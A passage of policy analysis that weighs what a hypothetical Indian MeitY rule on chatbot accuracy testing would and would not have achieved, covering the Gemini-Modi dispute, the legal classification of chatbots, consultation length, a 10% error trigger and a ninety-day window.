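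The redesign would not have settled the dispute that preceded the advisory, which was over Gemini's reply when asked whether Narendra Modi is a fascist. No official source gives a correct answer to that question, so a test of voting errors could not have covered the reply, and the rule would not have helped a ministry that wanted to control such replies. It also would not have dealt with deepfakes, or with false answers from small services and models that people run on their own computers.

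The rule would have had a firmer legal basis than an advisory, but it would still have been open to challenge because it treated chatbots as intermediaries, a classification that MeitY's own committee later found unclear. Ten days of consultation would have favoured companies with lawyers ready to reply. The 10% trigger would have been a guess, because nobody had yet run the test, but MeitY could have used the first results to set a better one. Ninety days would also have been too short to learn much about slower harms, such as biased decisions on loans or jobs. MeitY would have needed a longer-lasting reporting duty for those.
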